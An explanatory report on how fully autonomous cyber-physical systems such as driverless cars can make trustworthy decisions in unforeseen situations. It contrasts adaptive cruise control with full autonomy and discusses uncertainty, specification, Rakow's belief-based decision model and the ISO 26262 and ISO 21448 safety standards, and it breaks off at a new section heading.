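# Trustworthy decisions by fully autonomous cyber-physical systems in unexpected situations

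## What a fully autonomous machine has to decide

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses the physical world and acts on it in real time. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) also lists automated surgery robots, flexible production plants and smart electricity grids. Many of these machines have a human supervisor who steps in when something goes wrong. A fully autonomous machine has no supervisor, and sooner or later it will meet a situation for which its designers specified no behaviour. It must then decide what to do, and continuing as before counts as a decision, because a car at motorway speed keeps moving even if its software has not selected a response.

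Engineers disagree about how to make a fully autonomous machine's decisions in unexpected situations good enough to rely on. Some would settle every decision before the machine goes into service. Others would allow it only actions that a proof covers. A third group would build it to reason about things it has never encountered, and a fourth would have it stop or call a person.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated driving will have to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Such a driver can steer round an unexpected obstacle, such as a mattress on the road, without having learned a specific rule for it.

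### The loop of sensing, planning and acting

Rueß and Burton describe the control of such a machine as a loop. Sensors deliver raw data, which perception software turns into a model of the surroundings. A planner uses that model to pick an action, and actuators (brakes, steering, motors) carry it out. The action changes the world, and the sensors pick up the change. In their running example, automatic emergency braking, the model might hold the position, outline and motion of every nearby car and cyclist.

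The planner works only on the model of the road. Engineers often call the model's contents the system's beliefs, a technical term that doesn't imply the system has a mind. Beliefs can be wrong, for example when lens flare distorts a camera image or a manhole cover produces a false radar echo. Even when every sensor works, beliefs are coarse. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) represents this with estimates *w′* that each correspond to potentially many actual situations *w*. For example, "stationary object, half a metre high" fits both a crate of tools and an empty bag, and the planner has to choose one action for both.

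The loop is harder to build for some jobs than for others. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compares a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a football robot and a driverless car. The thermostat switches on at one temperature and off at another, and its readings need no interpretation. Nobody can work out all of the chess robot's moves in advance, but the board is static and the rules are fixed. Football adds moving players and strict time limits. The car has those difficulties too, and the number of other road users changes unpredictably, traffic rules are hard to state formally, and the car's goals may conflict with those of other cars.

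Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. He splits it into five functions: perceiving, updating a model of the environment, choosing among goals, planning, and self-adaptation. A thermostat is automated but not autonomous, because its designers fixed both its goals and its responses.

A machine does not need great intelligence to make its own decisions. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions in a complex environment. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026), Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues give a rule-based autopilot as an example of autonomy without artificial intelligence.

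### Who answers for what the machine cannot handle

The usual scale for cars is set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels describe who has which role, not how well the machine drives. The only difference between levels that matters here is whether a person remains responsible for what the machine cannot handle.

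At Levels 1 and 2 of SAE International's scale of driving automation, the driver supervises the automated function and does the rest of the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a driver notices in a curve that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead, and brakes. A driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving, but a person must be ready to take over and gets at least several seconds' notice. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to be ready to take over. If something fails, or if the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, normally a stable stop.

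People usually use "fully autonomous" to mean Levels 4 and 5, though SAE International lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) says that at these levels the developers and distributors take over responsibility for hazards that the human operator used to deal with. The developers have to deal with these hazards in advance, including ones they may never have seen, whereas the operator could see a hazard while dealing with it.

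To keep that job finite, developers limit the machine to an operational design domain, the set of stated conditions for which they designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The draft UN rule required manufacturers to describe the domain in some detail. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, lists geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and surrounding traffic.

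A description like that covers conditions but leaves out most events. A dry motorway in daylight with clear lane markings may be inside the domain, but a load can still fall off a lorry there. Rueß and Burton use the term open context for an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour for every set of conditions. Public roads are an open context, unlike a chessboard. They also change over time, so conditions appear years later that did not exist when the designers did their work.

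An unexpected situation is one for which the designers specified no behaviour. It may involve something new, but often every part is familiar and only the combination is new. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that resulted from four factors together, none of them strange alone: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020) points out that attackers also create unexpected situations, because they look for whatever the developers did not prepare for.

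The same paper considers the objection that it is unreasonable to ask a machine to handle what its makers did not expect. It replies that unusual combinations of events will keep occurring whatever engineers do, so the machine, like a person, has to react properly the first time it meets one. This is an argument that machines need the ability, and it leaves open whether anyone can build a machine that has it.

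### Three kinds of uncertainty

An autonomous machine can face different kinds of uncertainty that need quite different remedies. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) distinguish three kinds and explain them using an imaginary universe that contains two planets.

Suppose an astronomer repeatedly logs the positions of two planets and builds a table of how often each one appears in each region of space. The table gives the probability that a planet is in a given region, but not its exact current position. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty, and more sightings will not remove it as long as the astronomer keeps to this kind of model. Newton's laws would predict the positions exactly, so aleatory uncertainty depends partly on the choice of model. The probabilities in the table are also slightly off because they are based on a limited number of sightings.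 This uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and each new sighting reduces it.

Then the planets start to move in a way that fits neither the table nor Newton's equations for two bodies, because there is a third planet. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, which means that the designers' description of the world leaves out something relevant. More sightings of the two known planets would refine the table without correcting it, so the astronomer has to rewrite the model.

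A car has all three kinds of uncertainty. Its braking distance varies a little by chance from one stop to the next on the same road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives wheel diameters as an example of missing knowledge. The car needs them to measure its speed, and its estimate of them is poor just after it starts but soon improves with measurements. Something missing from the description altogether is harder to illustrate, because designers could add any example they think of to the next version. It could be a type of object or a way for a familiar object to behave.

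The wheel-diameter paper treats the distinction between chance and missing knowledge as useful but not crucial, since engineers can express both as probabilities and combine them in a single estimate of risk. That only works if the model contains a quantity that can be given a probability, and for the third planet there was none. Gansch and Adee admit that missing knowledge is hard to separate in practice from things missing from the model, and they suggest surprise as a rough test. They keep the distinction because the remedies differ. Sensors with overlapping fields of view help against a poor measurement but hardly help against something the model leaves out. For that, Gansch and Adee put more hope in observing machines in service and correcting them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) states that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it.

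Rakow (2023) notes in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that a car must keep driving even when it has no information on whether the road ahead is slippery, because it cannot and should not stop on the spot.

### Valid, sound and actionable decisions

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) detects a fallen load 50 m ahead. Its software and brakes take 0.5 s to respond, during which it covers 15 m. It then slows at 8 m/s². Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), here 900/16, or about 56 m. The car therefore needs about 71 m to stop, which is 21 m more than it has.

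A decision is actionable if the machine can carry it out in the time and with the control it has, and if it leaves the machine in a state it can manage. "Stop before the load" is therefore not actionable. "Brake as hard as possible" can be carried out, but the car would still hit the load at roughly 18 m/s (66 km/h). To stop within 50 m, the car would have needed to be travelling at no more than about 24.5 m/s when the load came into view. The actionable decisions in an emergency depend a good deal on decisions the car made earlier, when nothing was wrong.

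Swerving gives a different result. At an unchanged 30 m/s, the car reaches the load in about 1.7 s, and the delay takes up 0.5 s of that. Moving 2 m sideways in the remaining 1.2 s requires a sideways acceleration of about 3 m/s², well within the grip of tyres that can brake at 8 m/s². Straightening up carries the car about 2 m further sideways, into the next lane. If that lane is free, the swerve is actionable. If a lorry occupies it, the car can still begin the swerve but will finish it in a state it cannot manage.

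Now suppose that the car's beliefs are "the load is solid" and "the next lane is free", and that its most important goal is to avoid a collision. Swerving is then a valid decision, meaning one that follows from the system's beliefs, goals and constraints. A sound decision is a valid one whose underlying beliefs and assumptions are true enough of the actual situation. If the load is an empty bag that the car could have driven over, the decision to swerve violently at motorway speed is still valid, but it is unsound because the belief that the load is solid is false.

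The bag example is plausible. SAE International describes a similar case in which a driverless vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A person at a distance looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. That vehicle has time to wait for an answer, but the car on the motorway has only 1.7 s. The car could also mistake a crate for a bag. Its decision to drive on would then be just as valid and just as unsound, but the outcome would be much worse.

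A bad outcome does not show that a decision was bad, as a toy model in Rakow's *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) illustrates. ("Doxastic" means "relating to belief".) Two cars approach each other, and the automated one must decide whether to turn left across the other's path. The turn is safe if the other car is fast, but the cars collide if it is slow. The automated car cannot observe directly whether the other is fast or slow, but it has a colour sensor, and its stored knowledge links red with fast and blue with slow. Rakow then supposes that the sensor is broken and permanently swaps the two colours, so the automated car takes a slow blue car for a fast red one. Turning is the best choice given its beliefs, so the decision is valid even though it causes a crash.

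Rakow also considers a program that does the opposite of what the beliefs recommend. With the swapped sensor, it gets every case right, but she does not count it as deciding autonomously because it turns just when its own projection shows a collision. Her definition requires that the action be the best one according to the system's beliefs, and that the system do no worse than a strategy that acts directly on the same observations. The beliefs can simplify the world as long as they capture enough of how it works, which is what "true enough" means in the definition of soundness.

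A system's beliefs can also leave it with no basis for a choice. In Rakow's framework, this happens when a belief holds several possible realities and the best action differs between them. The car on the motorway may face this problem. If the next lane is empty, swerving avoids a collision whether the load is a crate or a bag. But if a motorcycle is coming up fast in that lane, the right choice depends on what the load is, which the car does not know.

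No standard sets out this triad of valid, sound and actionable, and the definitions here are working ones. "Valid" and "sound" come from logic, where an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises and sound if the premises are also true. Engineers use related words differently, and by "validation" they usually mean checking that the right thing was specified, as opposed to checking that the machine meets the specification. For Máté and colleagues, a whole system is valid when it performs as intended and fulfils its requirements. When *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* concludes that such systems will never be "perfectly valid", the phrase does not refer to logical validity.

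The engineers' sense covers a gap left by the triad of valid, sound and actionable. A car that ranks its paintwork above a cyclist's safety could make decisions that meet all three criteria but that nobody would want. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) names as an open problem how to check that a system's decisions in unpredictable surroundings match what its users would have wanted. Rueß and Burton report a proposal that lists this match separately, as "intent", alongside correct behaviour in foreseeable conditions and the absence of unacceptable harm. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* treats even the definition of a correct decision as unsolved for surroundings that neither the designer nor the machine has represented in more than outline.

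### Trustworthiness and felt trust

People's trust in a machine may not match how trustworthy it is. Máté and colleagues describe trust as a psychological state, a person's willingness to depend on a system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system itself. They cite an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A machine that would cope with every fallen load would still fall short of this definition if nobody could show that it would. Trustworthiness is therefore best understood as the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system.

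There is little agreement on how to measure trustworthiness. Máté and colleagues gathered 128 works on the subject and found shared themes, such as dependability, transparency and security, but no mature scheme for autonomous systems that included measures. Their own proposal requires that the system dependably do what it should and that the people concerned be able to assess whether it does.

Surveys of how safe passengers feel measure only trust. A passenger who has taken two hundred uneventful rides in a driverless car will probably feel safe on the next one, but those rides provide almost no evidence of what the car will do when something falls off a lorry in front of it.

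## How the requirements differ from those for distance keeping

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the vehicle in front. The driver chooses a cruising speed, and the function slows the car when it catches up with slower traffic. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) states that most car models on the market offer it. It is a typical fixed-task function: an automated function with one stated goal and known inputs, where a human remains responsible for everything else. Engineers have good methods for showing that such a function works, but several of the assumptions behind those methods fail when no human has that responsibility.

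### The control law

Engineers first choose a desired gap, d*. It usually grows with speed:

d* = d₀ + h·v

Here v is the car's own speed, d₀ is the gap it should keep when standing still, and h is the time gap in seconds. With d₀ = 5 m and h = 1.5 s, the desired gap is 5 + 1.5 × 30 = 50 m at 30 m/s and 20 m at 10 m/s. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* reports that a constant time gap is the most common strategy in adaptive cruise control, and that human drivers keep a time gap of 1 to 2 seconds.

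A second formula turns the measured gap d and the speed u of the vehicle in front into an acceleration:

a = k₁(d − d*) + k₂(u − v)

The first term corrects the gap and the second corrects the difference in speed. Engineers choose the constants k₁ and k₂, which they call gains. For example, k₁ might be 0.2 s⁻² and k₂ might be 0.6 s⁻¹. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 45 m because someone merged, the first term gives −1 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the vehicle in front has also slowed to 28 m/s, the second term adds −1.2 m/s². The desired gap will also shrink a little as the car slows.

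*Multi-Objective H∞ Control for String Stability of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2021) points out that a constant time gap leads to a linear control law, whereas a variable one leads to a nonlinear law. With a linear law, doubling the errors doubles the response, so engineers can work out much of the car's behaviour on paper.

### What engineers can check about it

The checks include stability, which means that errors shrink towards zero over time. With the gains above, a gap that starts 5 m too short recovers to within half a metre of the target in about ten seconds, without overshooting.

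A line of cars needs a stricter property. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) describes cars as string stable if small disturbances fade as they pass back along the line. Otherwise a light touch of the brakes at the front can become a hard stop twenty cars behind. For the law above, and ignoring delays, the condition is

h²k₁ + 2hk₂ ≥ 2

With h = 1.5 s the left side is 0.45 + 1.8 = 2.25, so disturbances fade. With h = 1 s it is only 1.4, and slow disturbances grow from car to car. If the cars keep a fixed distance regardless of speed, h = 0 and the left side is zero, so no choice of gains makes disturbances fade. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018) proves this more generally for linear controllers that react only to the distance ahead, under a mild technical condition. However, *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* cites experiments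 in which a long time gap reduced road capacity.

Engineers can also measure how long the sensors and brakes take to respond, repeat the calculation with that delay included, and work out the range the sensor needs. Suppose a car at 30 m/s approaches a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, and should slow down at a comfortable 2 m/s² and end up 35 m behind it. The gap shrinks by 5 m during a delay of 0.5 s and by another 25 m during braking, so the sensor must detect the vehicle at least 65 m away.

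Engineers can calculate failure rates in a similar way. If a radar fails once in 100,000 hours and its self-test misses one failure in a hundred, an undetected failure occurs about once in ten million hours. These figures are invented, but manufacturers can measure the real ones. All of these checks have definite answers, and engineers can complete them before the first car is sold.

### Why the correct gap is too short for a fallen load

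A car travelling at 30 m/s, 50 m behind the vehicle in front, meets the specification exactly. If the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after about 56 m. The following car needs about 71 m to stop if it brakes equally hard after a delay of 0.5 s. It has 50 + 56 = 106 m, so it stops with 35 m to spare.

If the fallen load is lying still 50 m ahead in place of the braking vehicle, the car still needs 71 m to stop but has only 50 m, so it hits the load. The gap was correct in both cases, but the design assumes that whatever is in front cannot stop instantly.

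This assumption is built into the time gap. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* defines the time gap as the time until a collision if the vehicle in front stops suddenly and the car behind keeps its speed. This gives the following car a constant time to react, but no room to brake. The desired gap grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the figures used here, the desired gap and the full stopping distance are both 35 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Above that speed, a car keeping the desired gap cannot stop in time for a stationary object.

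The design also assumes that a driver is watching. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard for adaptive cruise control, the function is "not required to react to stationary or slow moving objects". A draft revision by ISO keeps this sentence. Under the standard, some versions are expected to try to stop behind a vehicle they are already tracking, but only within their limited braking ability. If that limit were 4 m/s², the car in the first example would need about 128 m to stop and would hit the vehicle in front unless the driver braked harder.

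If a driver notices the load only when it is 50 m away and takes 1.5 s to react, the car covers 45 m before the brakes come on and hits the load at almost full speed. Drivers prevent such crashes mainly by dropping back earlier, when they notice that the load on a lorry is shifting or see brake lights further up the road.

### The two kinds of system compared

| Requirement | Distance keeping | Full autonomy on public roads |
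|---|---|---|
| Goals | Hold the desired gap | Safety, legality, progress and passengers' wishes, which may conflict |
| Inputs | Own speed, gap, speed of the vehicle in front | Anything that could affect the choice, including things no designer listed |
| Specification | A formula with permitted errors | Incomplete, and partly written for human interpretation |
| Fallback | The driver | The machine must reach a minimal risk condition by itself |
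| Time to decide | Small corrections that later ones can undo | Sometimes under two seconds, for a choice that nobody can undo |
| Testing | A few numbers, each varied over a known range | A sample of situations that nobody can list in full |
| Explanation | Recalculate the command from the recorded inputs | Reconstruct what the machine believed and which options it had |
| Accountability | The driver supervises | Developers and distributors take on hazards that the driver used to handle |

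In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis list conflicting goals first among the ways the next generation of autonomous systems will differ from existing ones. Their example is a driverless vehicle that makes deliveries around a factory. If an urgent and expensive delivery becomes dangerous, the vehicle has to weigh the danger against the delay, and its decision also exposes the company that programmed it to legal and commercial risks. They doubt that anyone can prescribe in advance what the vehicle should do.

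The list also includes much less predictable surroundings. In 2019, they thought technology available then or soon after could probably handle known combinations of junction layout, traffic volume and driver type. They expected more trouble from cyclists weaving between road and pavement, spoken instructions from police officers, badly marked diversions and landslides that emergency services have not yet reached. Several of these can happen at once.

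Their remaining difference is richer collaboration with people. A driver can cancel cruise control by pressing the brake pedal. A factory worker who has just dropped a contact lens in front of the delivery vehicle has no pedal, and the vehicle's sensors cannot see the lens, so the worker needs another way to stop the vehicle immediately. People may also give such a vehicle more room than they would give a human driver, or take more liberties with it. In either case, the traffic differs from what the designers planned for.

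Choosing the inputs is also harder. For distance keeping, engineers decide once and for all that the three numbers in the table are enough. Rakow gives a case in which the relevant information depends on the decision. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing must detect that people want to cross, but it can brake without counting them. It does need the count to decide whether a detour would save time, because a large group takes longer to cross.

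Cruise control also allows more time to correct errors. If one measurement is slightly wrong, the function brakes a little too much and can adjust after the next measurement. A swerve to avoid a load 50 m ahead has to begin almost at once, and the decision cannot be reversed when the car is already halfway into the next lane.

### The assumptions of traditional safety engineering

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering assumes that there is a responsible human to fall back on, that the machine behaves deterministically, that its operating context is well defined, and that engineers can specify the correct behaviour completely before the machine goes into service. Adaptive cruise control fits these assumptions fairly well. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) likewise describes existing practice as limited to deterministic systems, such as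 aircraft autopilots, that operate in well-defined contexts and usually rely on a human as the last resort.

The first difference from distance keeping is that a fully autonomous system cannot rely on a human to take over. Rueß and Burton point out that even automatic emergency braking has to act without human help, because people react too slowly.

Determinism matters because of testing. A deterministic machine responds in the same way to the same inputs from the same starting state, so a test shows what it will do whenever that situation recurs. Rueß and Burton argue that machines that make their own judgements from what they know lose some of this testability but gain flexibility.

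Testing would be difficult even for a perfectly repeatable machine, because there are so many situations. Distance keeping depends on three numbers, so trying a hundred values of each takes a million simulated runs, which a computer can manage. Describing a road scene by forty yes-or-no features gives about a trillion combinations, and these still leave out any feature that nobody thought to include.

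A vehicle can also pass a test despite misidentifying what is around it. Harel, Marron and Sifakis imagine placing two posts just far enough apart for the factory vehicle to pass between them. The vehicle drives through, apparently correctly, but it may have misidentified one of the posts. Testers therefore need to check how the vehicle identified the posts as well as where it drove. Cruise control requires less checking because it represents its surroundings with only a few measurements.

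Designers often turn to artificial intelligence when they cannot know all the details of the context beforehand, so the assumptions of a well-defined context and a complete specification both fail. Conventional risk estimates start from a list of hazards with a probability for each, and a hazard missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk. The assumption of a complete specification also fails for machines that keep learning in service, because their behaviour may change after engineers have verified it. Rueß and Burton conclude that established standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software cannot readily be applied to such systems.

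They describe their paper as deliberately provocative and say that many of its claims still need to be substantiated or disproved. They also write about artificial intelligence in general, although some of the failures have little to do with it. A car running only hand-written rules would face the same fallen load, and its rules would be just as incomplete. Harel, Marron and Sifakis say that many of the challenges would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning.

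### Why the wanted behaviour is hard to state

Engineers can specify the required behaviour for distance keeping in one line, but the requirements for driving come partly from traffic law written for people. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code as an example. The rule tells drivers who have just overtaken to return to the left at the first opportunity, but adds "do not cut in". Learner drivers find out what this means through practice and correction.

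An engineer might translate "do not cut in" as "leave at least 1.5 s behind you", which is 45 m at 30 m/s. Suppose the gap between the overtaken car and the next vehicle is 60 m. A car 5 m long that leaves 45 m behind it has only 10 m in front, far too little for the distance-keeping rule. Under these two rules, the car must stay in the overtaking lane while traffic remains dense. A human driver would probably move into the gap and then let the distance in front grow. The engineer can add an exception for this case, but must then specify how small a distance is acceptable and for how long.

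Other rules depend on what other people do. Abeywickrama and colleagues quote the instruction not to pull out "so as to cause another driver to slow down". To apply it, the car has to predict the other driver's behaviour. If a driver doesn't behave as assumed in the specification, any safety argument based on that assumption is in doubt.

Assumptions that people take for granted are easy to forget. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Engineers give this requirement to a program that tries to construct a controller to meet it, and the program reports that no such controller exists. Nobody has stated that walls stay still, so in the worst case a wall moves and hits the robot. Once the engineers add that walls cannot move, the program can find a controller.

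The warehouse example implies a trade-off in open contexts. If engineers assume too little, no behaviour can satisfy the specification. Assuming more makes the specification achievable, but it then no longer covers situations in which the assumption is false. The time gap in cruise control and formal rules for a safe following distance involve the same trade-off, and the fallen load violates their assumptions.

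Sometimes it is unclear what a system should do even when everyone can see the situation. In another example from Abeywickrama and colleagues, an automated car has to cross a market square full of people strolling across the road. Waiting until the way is completely clear is safest, but the car might wait for hours. Creeping forward encourages people to make way but puts them at slightly more risk. A specification would have to state how much extra risk is acceptable for how much progress, which human drivers decide without using numbers.

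Users may also discover what they want only by watching a machine do something else. Harel, Marron and Sifakis mention an automated golf cart or delivery vehicle that follows the same path so precisely that it wears out the grass. Nobody would have thought to require it to vary its path. They also ask whether the specification for a cleaning robot should describe the robot's movements, the dirt it should remove or the finished state of the room.

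Developers can avoid some of this work by training a component on examples of good human behaviour instead of writing a requirement, but it is then unclear what the component should do in situations the examples do not cover. Abeywickrama and colleagues raise this problem for drones that learn to land in gusty wind. Their paper came out of a workshop, so it is good evidence of what specialists find difficult, but it does not measure how many accidents result from poor specifications. They also note that most planned driverless systems depend on a carefully limited operational design domain. Such limits reduce the number of rules and exceptions to specify, but they cannot keep a fallen load off a public road.

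### Automatic and autonomous decisions

Rakow formally distinguishes automatic from autonomous decisions. An autonomous system "simulates" its possible actions in every version of reality consistent with its beliefs, and picks one that does best in all of them. A system decides automatically if it follows a rule whose output need not make sense given those beliefs.

Her main example, in which a sensor confuses red and blue, shows that the autonomous decision can be the worse one. The road is a row of squares. The automated car starts on square 1 and the other car on square 4, and they drive towards each other in separate lanes. At square 2, the automated car can turn across the other car's lane. Its most important goal is to avoid a collision, and its second is to make the turn.

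In the first step, the automated car moves to square 2. A slow car moves from square 4 to square 3, while a fast one moves from square 4 to square 2. In the second step, both kinds move one square. If the automated car turns in this step, it enters the other lane at square 2 just as a slow car arrives there. A fast car would have moved on to square 1, so the turn would be safe.

The automated car's sensor swaps red and blue, so the car mistakes red cars for blue ones and blue cars for red ones. An engineer who has noticed the fault leaves the car's beliefs unchanged and adds a rule that reverses its action. The table shows the results, and its last two rows extend Rakow's example to a repaired sensor.

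| Sensor | Other car | Car that follows its beliefs | Car with the reversing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps colours | Slow | Turns and collides | Drives straight on, safely |
| Swaps colours | Fast | Drives on and misses a safe turn | Turns safely |
| Repaired | Slow | Drives straight on, safely | Turns and collides |
| Repaired | Fast | Turns safely | Drives on and misses a safe turn |

The blind rule does better with the faulty sensor because it relies on the engineer's knowledge of the fault, which the car lacks. Once a mechanic fixes the sensor, that knowledge is out of date and the blind rule does worse.

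Timing also matters, because a false belief does no harm if the car corrects it before it has to act. In another version, the sensor swaps colours only when the cars are at least two squares apart. The automated car starts with a false belief, but after one step it sees the true colour, corrects the belief and chooses properly. Rakow also constructs a car that is wrong about the other car's colour throughout but still always picks the right action, because its errors happen to cancel out.

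Rakow nevertheless expects autonomous systems to be more capable in new situations. A set of rules may not cover an unforeseen event, whereas a system with a good model of the world can predict the likely results of each action. Rules for rare events are also hard to validate in service because they are seldom triggered.

This argument is plausible, but her framework doesn't test it. All her results concern a finite model of the world that engineers write at design time and treat as the truth. Within that model, an algorithm can determine whether any beliefs would let the car do as well as if it knew everything. She leaves cases where the real world differs from the model to later design steps. A car can predict the consequences of hitting an unfamiliar object only if its model gets the object's relevant properties roughly right.

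### Explanation and accountability

An engineer can explain why cruise control braked by putting the recorded gap and the two speeds into the formula and getting the same acceleration. An explanation of a swerve has to include what the car believed the obstacle was, whether it thought the next lane was free, and why it rejected braking. In Rakow's car with the reversing rule, the beliefs would even give a misleading explanation. The record would show that the car turned although it expected turning to cause a collision, which only the engineer's rule can explain.

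Abeywickrama and colleagues say that existing guidance does not specify what counts as an explanation or how to construct one, and that it usually deals with artificial intelligence in general. A passenger, a manufacturer and an accident investigator would also each need a different explanation. The data for these explanations must be recorded as events happen, so designers have to plan for explanation from the start.

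Accountability is also harder to assign. A driver using cruise control is responsible for supervising it. For autonomous systems, Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that regulators should begin by mapping who is responsible for what, including the people who design, deploy and manage the machine. They claim, without giving figures, that the vast majority of system failures come from mistakes in the organisation around the machine.

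### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One could object that full autonomy merely makes familiar problems worse, and Abeywickrama and colleagues largely agree. They write that many of the challenges they describe also occur in other safety-critical systems, and that autonomous systems make these challenges worse because they operate in such uncertain surroundings.

Simple functions do not always satisfy the traditional assumptions either. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration. The software contained possible race conditions, meaning its result could depend on which part of the program read a sensor first. NASA's investigators called it "untestable", even though its task was much narrower than driving. Cruise control also has incomplete information about the road, which is why the fallen load is a problem for it.

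Rakow's distinction does not sharply separate the two kinds of machine. Engineers could build a controller that forms beliefs about the traffic, compares possible actions and always chooses the acceleration given by the cruise-control formula. It would decide autonomously by her definition, but nobody could tell it apart from ordinary cruise control by watching the car.

The objection is right that the technical difficulties increase gradually, but responsibility changes more abruptly. The specification for cruise control can leave out fallen loads because the driver is responsible for them. The same is mostly true of emergency braking. Nobody can take over during the manoeuvre, but Rueß and Burton describe it as bringing the car to a safe and controllable state, from which the driver may resume control. If the function fails to brake at all, the driver is still supposed to be driving.

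In a driverless car, no person is responsible for handling situations that the specification omits. The developers should add fallen loads to the list of situations the car must handle, but the car must also handle the ones they forget. Distance keeping never has to meet this requirement, however difficult the traffic, because a human driver remains responsible.

The practical effect on safety depends on how good the human fallback was. A driver looking at a phone is responsible for avoiding the fallen load but will probably hit it. A driverless car that sees the load and brakes after half a second would at least hit it more slowly.

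## The view that decisions should be settled before deployment

Engineers who want to settle decisions before deployment think people should make the hard choices in advance, when they have more time and mistakes are still easy to correct. The car that meets a fallen load on the motorway has 1.7 s before it reaches the load. Its developers could have spent weeks on the same situation, simulating it thousands of times, consulting specialists and explaining their solution to a regulator.

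In this approach, developers restrict the operational design domain, search it for scenarios in which the machine could do harm, and specify and test a response to each one. They then show that any scenarios they missed are acceptably rare. They present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Designers can specify how a car should behave in each category of situation, without foreseeing every object that might fall off a lorry. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying assumption that an infinite number of possible scenarios falls into a finite set of categories. For example, a mattress, a crate and a roll of carpet can all count as "stationary object too high to drive over", and the car can follow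 the same rule for all three. If the designers have specified behaviour for a category, a situation within it is not unexpected for the car, even if it would astonish a human driver.

Supporters can also point out that a machine that works out its own response may choose one that nobody has tested. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on regulating automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) argue that systems able to change their own goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open contexts, because this would add further uncertainty.

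### Faults and insufficiencies

Two international standards for road vehicles cover different causes of harm. One of them, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken radar connection that causes a car to hit a fallen load. Under this standard, engineers model the system, work out what happens if each component fails, and then remove the danger or add a safeguard.

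A car with no broken parts can also hit the load. For example, its designers may have programmed the radar to ignore stationary objects so that the car does not brake for every manhole cover. The radar then works as intended, but the intended function is not good enough. ISO 21448 calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Burton and McDermid explain that the standard also covers the limits of sensors and machine-learning components, and foreseeable misuse by people.

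ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. Low sun that blinds a camera is a well-understood example. Engineers can add a second type of sensor or exclude low sun from the operational design domain.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples in this table are illustrative.

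| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows a lorry on a dry road | Low sun hides the end of a queue from the camera |
| Unknown | An odd event that the car happens to handle well | An odd event that the car handles badly and that nobody has found |

Developers try to find unknown hazardous scenarios and then make them harmless by changing the design or the domain. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they must explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

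The risk of a class of scenarios depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does, not just on how many scenarios there are. Developers cannot always calculate how often two conditions coincide by multiplying their probabilities, because the conditions may not be independent. Suppose that low sun occurs during 5% of driving time and the end of a traffic queue during 2%. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.1% of the time. But both are common in the evening rush hour, so the true figure could be many times higher. ISO 21448 requires developers to take such dependence into account.

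The standard does not set how much risk may remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but finds no numerical limits on the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. A manufacturer can therefore follow every step and still have to decide, or ask a regulator, how much risk is acceptable.

### A pedestrian between parked cars

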